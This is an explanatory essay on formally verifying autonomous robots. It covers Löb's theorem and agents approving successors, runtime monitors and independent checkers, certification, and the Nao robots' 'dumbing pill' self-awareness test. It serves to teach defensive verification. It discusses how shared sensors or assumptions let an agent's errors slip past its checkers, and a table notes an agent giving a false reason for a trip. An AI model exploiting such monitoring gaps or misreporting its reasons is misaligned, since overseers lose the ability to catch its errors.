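Now suppose that the patrol robot carries out an action only after S has proved the action safe. The agent wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same policy and uses the same system S, but on a faster computer. It doesn't know in advance which actions the successor will choose. To approve the handover, it must prove for every possible action a that

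□safe(a) → safe(a)

Suppose an agent that reasons in a formal system S wants to approve a successor that also uses S. To approve all the successor's actions in advance, the agent would have to prove in S that, for every action a, if S proves safe(a), then a is safe. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove safe(a) for every action, including driving down the stairs. So either S proves falsehoods or the agent cannot give this general approval. The same problem arises if the "successor" is the same agent tomorrow.

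*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a stranger case. An agent that proves "the action is safe, or S can prove that it is safe" still cannot conclude that the action is safe, even though it seems safe either way. To draw that conclusion from the second possibility, the agent needs the general trust in S that it cannot have. The paper also shows that adding new principles to S does not help, since Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged system too.

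Limiting the length of proofs does not avoid the problem either, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to limited proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version to study a program that cooperates in a game only if it finds a proof, within a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate. When the program plays against a copy of itself and the limit is high enough, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

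### Replies from work on reflective agents

One reply is to give the successor a weaker system. If S₁ consists of S plus the principle that whatever S proves is true, an agent that uses S₁ can trust a successor that uses S. But each handover uses up one level. An agent that uses S₃ can pass control to one that uses S₂, then control can pass to one that uses S₁, and then to one that uses S, which has the original problem.

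Ahrenbach changes the logic of belief and knowledge instead. He shows that the problem also affects beliefs that may be false. Suppose an agent believes it holds no contradictory beliefs, has positive introspection and can reason about self-referential sentences. Substituting a contradiction for p in Löb's theorem then shows that the agent believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid this result. He keeps the principle that knowledge is true, and he thinks any humanlike reasoner must handle self-reference. If the usual rules of inference are also kept, positive introspection must be dropped. That is reasonable for modelling real agents, which often violate the axiom anyway, but it makes the logic less useful to engineers who want a guarantee that an agent knows its own beliefs.

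Trust might also be possible without proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers programs that estimate how likely a claim is to be true by weighing arguments that fall short of proof. If such a program learned that a good argument for a claim exists, it could perhaps update its estimate without seeing the argument. The paper notes that Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, but nobody yet understands such an estimator well enough to investigate the question properly.

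For the robots in this field, the most practical response is to accept a weaker guarantee. An agent that cannot trust every proof its successor might find can still check each proof the successor presents. It can also verify a particular property, such as that the successor never orders a move to the bedroom, by searching the successor's states. Gwendolen agents choose actions by matching plans with beliefs, not by proving theorems about their own proofs. Löb's theorem therefore does not stop AJPF from checking a repaired plan, although AJPF cannot establish its own correctness.

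### Who checks the checker?

If a second program checks the first, a third may be needed to check the second, and so on. Engineers usually end this regress by making the last checker simple enough for people to verify by other means. Fisher and colleagues point out that a runtime monitor is often easier to verify than the system it monitors, because it is simpler.

A simple checker is of limited use if it shares the agent's weaknesses. If the battery gauge sticks at "full", the battery rule will keep passing while the charge runs out. If the computer stops, the internal checks stop too, and the lack of alarms looks the same as normal operation. On Deep Space 1, the Executive could not report its own deadlock, but people on the ground noticed that the engine was still running.

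A second checker can lose most of its benefit if it shares even a small part with the agent. Fisher and colleagues give fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight hours as a typical aviation target. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error once in 10⁵ hours, and a checker misses one error in 10⁴. If the two fail independently, an error gets through once in 10⁹ hours. But if 1 per cent of the agent's errors come from a faulty sensor that also causes the checker to miss them, an error gets through about once in 10⁷ hours, a hundred times as often.

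A small independent checker therefore needs its own sensor, processor and power supply. For the patrol robot, engineers could put a detector at the bedroom door that cuts power to the wheels if the robot approaches at night. This would stop the robot even if an obstacle had diverted it and its position sensor was wrong. An external verifier, such as a regulator or an independent team of engineers, has different strengths.

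| | Check inside the agent | Small independent checker | External verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can examine | Beliefs, goals and plans | A few signals from its own sensors | Code, design documents and test records |
| When it works | During operation | During operation | Before use and after changes |
| Robot diverted towards the bedroom | Notices if the position belief is right | Stops the robot at the door | Can foresee it if the model includes diversions |
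| False reason given for a trip | May find it in the log | Cannot detect it | Can test the agent with and without the reason |

The detector can act within a fraction of a second, but it has no information about the agent's purposes and would stop the robot even if the bedroom were on fire. An external verifier can consider whether the rule should have an exception for fires. It also has time for a long search and can question the engineers' assumptions. But it examines one version of the agent under stated conditions, and both the agent and the conditions can change afterwards.

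*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that designers and regulators deal with such changes by repeatedly revising the uses and contexts in which a system may operate. The patrol robot might start with permission to work in empty corridors by day, and get permission to work at night after some months of good records. Self-certification would fit well here, because the robot could report when it leaves its permitted conditions, while people outside the system would still decide whether to extend them. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) sets out a roadmap towards guidelines for regulators, who have yet to settle how to certify systems such as autonomous drones in civilian airspace.

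Separate hardware and a separate organisation do not guarantee independent judgement. If the agent's programmers, the maker of the door detector and the regulator all use the same floor plan, and it shows the bedroom in the wrong place, the detector will monitor the wrong door and every check will pass.

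## Would passing these checks show that a machine is self-aware?

Passing these checks would show that a machine has correct information about itself in the situations the engineers covered, but not that it has conscious experience. Researchers disagree about whether such information is enough to call a machine "self-aware". In 2015, journalists reported that a small robot had become self-aware. The robot's researchers published the proof that led to its answer, so readers can see what such a test can establish.

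### The dumbing-pill test

The philosopher Luciano Floridi described the test in 2005. Three robots each take one of five pills. Three of the pills do nothing, and the other two leave a robot unable to speak. A tester asks the robots which pill they received, and an answer counts only if the robot can prove it.

Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues describe their version in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (2015). They used three humanoid Nao robots with access to a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs. The researchers tapped sensors on the robots' heads instead of giving them pills, and muted two of them without telling them. When the tester asked the question, each robot tried to prove that it had not taken a dumbing pill, and failed. Each then tried to say "I don't know", but only the unmuted one made a sound. It heard itself, added that fact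 to its knowledge, searched again, found a proof and said, "Sorry, I know now!"

The researchers call this robot R3. It receives its pill at moment t2 and first answers at t4. In words, the proof has three lines:

| Line | R3 knows that | Where this comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If it took a dumbing pill at t2, it says nothing at t4 | A rule given to all the robots, and the order of the moments |
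| 2 | It said "I don't know" at t4 | Added after it spoke |
| 3 | It did not take a dumbing pill at t2 | Lines 1 and 2 |

The step to line 3 uses a rule of inference that the researchers also supplied:

K(p → ¬q) ∧ K q → K ¬p

K means "R3 knows that", p is "R3 took a dumbing pill at t2" and q is "R3 said something at t4".

### What the programmers supplied

The prover worked out how to reach line 3, but people supplied the rest. In a simulated version of the test, R3 displayed "I don't know" as text. It could not hear, so the software gave it line 2 as a substitute for recognising its own voice. Adding line 2 did not start the prover, so the tester had to type the question again. Bringsjord and colleagues explain both shortcuts, and add that they chose the form of the inference rule to make this example easier. The physical robot did hear itself and begin a second search, but the paper does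 not explain how it recognised the voice as its own.

The link between "I" and "R3" also came from outside the proof. In the paper's notation, line 2 is about "I" and the question is about "R3". A hospital patient who hears that "the person in bed 4 can go home" learns nothing about herself unless she knows that she is in bed 4. Similarly, in the researchers' logic, a belief about "I" does not by itself prove anything about a named robot. The printed premises do not include the fact that "I" is R3, so the software presumably treats the two as the same.

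Their earlier simulated robot, Cogito, relied on a similar built-in link to pass the mirror test, in which it had to notice a red mark on its forehead and wipe it off. Its rule was that any agent that twice makes the same movement at the same time as Cogito is Cogito's reflection. A second robot that copied its movements would fool it, and if that robot had a red mark, Cogito would wipe its own clean forehead.

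### Objections and replies

A programmer could make a machine pass the pill test without any reasoning by writing a single rule: "If you hear your own voice, say that you did not get a dumbing pill." Floridi's demand for a proof makes cheating harder, but the programmer could store the proof too. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that they aim to build machines that pass well-defined tests, which lets them avoid endless philosophical argument. This is a fair defence of the engineering, but it means accepting that the test alone cannot distinguish reasoning from a stored answer. A Robohub post makes a similar point about mirror tests, using the example of a robot that signals "that's me!" whenever its software detects a match, and concludes that we have to examine the mechanism inside.

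Even a robot that reasons might not be reasoning about itself. Only two of the five pills silence a robot, so if R3 hears no answer from either of the others, it can conclude that they took both silencing pills and that its own was harmless, without needing to hear its own voice. The published premises leave out the number of pills, so the prover could not have reasoned this way, but someone who heard only the answer could not tell how the robot had reached it.

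Another objection is that the result concerns only one puzzle. Suppose the tester can also play a recording of R3 saying "I don't know", and R3 adds line 2 whenever it hears its own voice.

| R3's state | Recording | R3 concludes | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can speak | No | It took no dumbing pill | Yes |
| Can speak | Yes | It took no dumbing pill | Yes |
| Muted | No | Nothing | Yes |
| Muted | Yes | It took no dumbing pill | No |

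The experiment covered only the two cases without a recording. In the last case the proof is still valid, but line 2 is false. The paper mentions that the voice could belong to another agent that sounds just like R3. It suggests that feedback from the robot's own speech hardware could help the robot recognise the voice, and such feedback would expose the recording. Bringsjord accepted that much remained to be done, and told Business Insider that the bigger challenge was "real time" self-awareness, in which robots act on new situations.

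The paper claims only that R3 satisfies "some of the structural requirements for self-consciousness". Bringsjord believes that real self-consciousness requires conscious experience and that no machine can have it, though he notes that some of his co-authors may disagree. He went a little further when speaking to reporters. According to The Robot Report, he said the exercise proved that robots can achieve some degree of self-awareness, and IFLScience (2015) quotes him as describing a "logical and a mathematical correlate to self-consciousness".

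### Three separate claims

"The robot is self-aware" can mean at least three things, and a formal specification can express them to different degrees.

| Claim | What a specification can express | Result for R3 |
|---|---|---|
| It represents facts about itself | All of it | It does |
| It uses them correctly across situations | All of it, for situations someone has described | Correct in the two cases tested |
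| It has conscious experience | Only conditions that some theory proposes | Not tested |

Engineers can check the first claim by finding the representation in the program. For the second, they could require that

□(B harmless_pill → harmless_pill)

in all four cases above. A model checker would find the violation in the fourth. It could not find one in a fifth case that nobody had thought of. Dennis and Fisher's questions for a self-aware system need only these two claims.

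The third claim is different because there is no agreed definition of conscious experience to put into a formula. Engineers could instead formalise a particular theory. Attention schema theory, for example, holds that awareness results from building an internal model of one's own attention, and a checker could establish that a program contains and updates such a model. But the theory's critics would dispute that the model produces experience, and a proof about the program cannot settle that dispute.

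*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) instead estimates the probability of consciousness under several rival views. One of its test cases is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords and following fixed scripts. The model starts with a one-in-six chance that ELIZA is conscious. Once the evidence is included, the chance falls to 3 per cent or less under every view. These numbers depend on the starting point and on how the model weighs evidence, but they show that humanlike replies are not enough under any of the views to make consciousness likely.

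### Levels of self-awareness

Engineers who want more precision than a yes or no often grade the first two claims. Lewis, Chandra and colleagues (2015) adapt five levels of self-awareness from the psychologist Ulric Neisser in *Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems*. The last column gives examples for the patrol robot.

| Level | The system can obtain knowledge of | Neisser's version | Patrol robot |
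|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | What is acting on it now | Ecological self | Something is pressing the bumper |
| Interaction | How its actions and others' responses are connected | Interpersonal self | People step aside when it beeps |
| Time | Past and likely future events | Extended self | The battery lasted four hours last night |
| Goal | Its current goals and constraints | Private self | It must reach waypoint 1 and avoid the bedroom |
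| Meta-self-awareness | Its own awareness and how it exercises it | Conceptual self | Its way of estimating its position has become unreliable |

Neisser's private self, in the fourth row, begins when people notice that nobody else can feel their pain. The engineering translation keeps only the system's access to its goals, so it does not involve experience.

Lewis and colleagues also require a system to be able to update its knowledge. Otherwise they regard it as "the product of a domain expert's programming". By this standard, a patrol robot with a fixed and perfectly accurate list of moves is not self-aware, while Stringer's agent, which relearns its action descriptions, could be. But the levels describe only what a system can learn, so engineers still have to check whether what it has learned is true.

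Other accounts are less hierarchical. *Synergizing Domain Expertise with Self-Awareness in Software Systems* (2020) treats the same five items as capabilities, and Lewis and colleagues agree that some systems need only one or two of them. *AI Awareness* (2025) describes self-awareness as a collection of functions, including agency, recognising oneself, sensing the body's internal state and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. A list like this suits verification better than a single grade because each item can have its own requirement.

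### Turning a level into a requirement

Meta-self-awareness sounds the hardest to test. *Hybrid Planning with Receding Horizon* (2021) makes it more manageable by separating the part that reasons from the part it reasons about, which might be a learning process or the resulting model. *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems* (2014) gives the example of a system that chooses between techniques while it runs.

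Suppose the patrol robot can estimate its position by counting wheel turns, which uses little power, or with a laser scanner, which uses more. Engineers could require that

□(error(wheels) > 20 → ◇≤5 B unreliable(wheels))

□(B unreliable(wheels) → ◇≤5 ¬using(wheels))

The error is in centimetres and the deadlines are in seconds. The first formula requires the robot to detect when its wheel count is wrong by more than 20 centimetres, and the second requires it to act on that belief. A robot that always believed its wheel count was unreliable would satisfy both, so a third requirement must allow the belief only if the error has exceeded 20 centimetres within, say, the last minute.

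To test this, engineers could make the wheels slip and measure the robot's true position with a ceiling camera. They could also calculate how much error the requirement allows. If slipping makes the wheel count 3 per cent too high and the robot travels at 1 metre per second, the error reaches 20 centimetres after about 7 metres. The robot may then take another ten seconds to switch, by which time the error is 50 centimetres. In a narrow corridor, the engineers would want shorter deadlines.

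### The European awareness projects

In 2021 the European Innovation Council, an EU funding body, invited researchers to define awareness and build it into machines. It funded eight projects under the title "Awareness Inside". *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) found that the projects did not agree on what awareness is. ASTOUND, which is building a chatbot based on attention schema theory, uses "awareness" and "artificial consciousness" almost interchangeably. EMERGE, which studies groups of simple robots, contrasts the two. In METATOOL, whose robots are meant to invent tools, awareness involves a robot monitoring its uncertainty about its task.

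SymAware has the closest connection with formal verification. Casablanca, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SymAware*, present software for simulating groups of agents. It represents an agent's awareness by four items: its belief about its state, its intent, its uncertainty and its risk. Risk is the probability that the agent will violate its specification φ, and the controller has to ensure that

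P(φ holds) > 1 − ε

where ε is the highest acceptable risk.

Ghosh, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Logic-based Knowledge Awareness for Autonomous Agents in Continuous Spaces*, apply temporal logic to a simulated car that does not know where the no-entry signs are. At first it only has to avoid obstacles until it reaches its target. When it detects a sign, it also has to obey

□(sign_detected → □¬no_entry)

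so it must never enter the street with the sign. The researchers divide the car's possible positions and directions into 78,725 states, and a program computes a new controller every 0.2 seconds that is guaranteed to satisfy the current specification. In the simulation, the car turned towards a closed street, detected the sign, turned back and reached its target by another route.

This improves on a controller that engineers compute once, before the trip. But the guarantee applies only to the signs detected so far, and if every route is closed, no controller can reach the target. Ghosh and colleagues leave moving obstacles and uncertain sensor data to future work. The knowledge in their example is also mostly about the street. The car's model of its own movement is fixed, and the method doesn't check whether the steering still matches that model.

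CoreSense, which the EU funded under a different call, aims to give robots a formal concept of understanding that supports self-awareness. The project runs from October 2022 to September 2026, according to CIIRC's *CoreSense* page. Its report for the period to March 2025, on CORDIS's *CoreSense* page, mentions an initial formal definition of understanding and three planned demonstrations, with manufacturing robots, inspection drones and social robots, but says it is too early for results with immediate impact. The outputs listed on CORDIS include work on extending Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, to modal and temporal logic. This could help engineers check statements such as "the robot believes that it believes it is at 0", which AJPF's property language cannot express.

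### Is "self-aware" the right word?

Supporters of the term argue that it gives engineers in different fields a common language for what a system should find out about itself. Engineers have also taken useful ideas from psychology, such as the distinction between public and private self-awareness. Researchers can test the hypothesis behind the term, which is that systems that know more about themselves are better at balancing conflicting goals in complex and changing surroundings.

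Critics can point to the confusion the term has caused. In a 2011 survey, Lewis and colleagues themselves found that computer scientists used it widely without a clear technical meaning and often made contradictory assumptions about it. Thirteen years later, the European projects still had no common definition of awareness. The requirements for the wheel count also work without the word.

Outside engineering, "self-aware" normally implies experience, which these tests do not establish. Bringsjord explains in a section of his paper that he does not think his robots are self-conscious, but Business Insider called him "the man who created the world's first self aware robot". People readily attribute minds to machines, as they did even to ELIZA, and calling a machine "self-aware" encourages them to do so.

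The term "self-aware" seems defensible among engineers who state which level they mean and how they tested it. With anyone else, it is safer to name the ability, for example "detects when its wheel count is wrong". A nurse who hears that the patrol robot is self-aware might reasonably expect it to notice that its camera has frozen, but a robot could meet every requirement for its wheel count and still be unable to detect a frozen camera.
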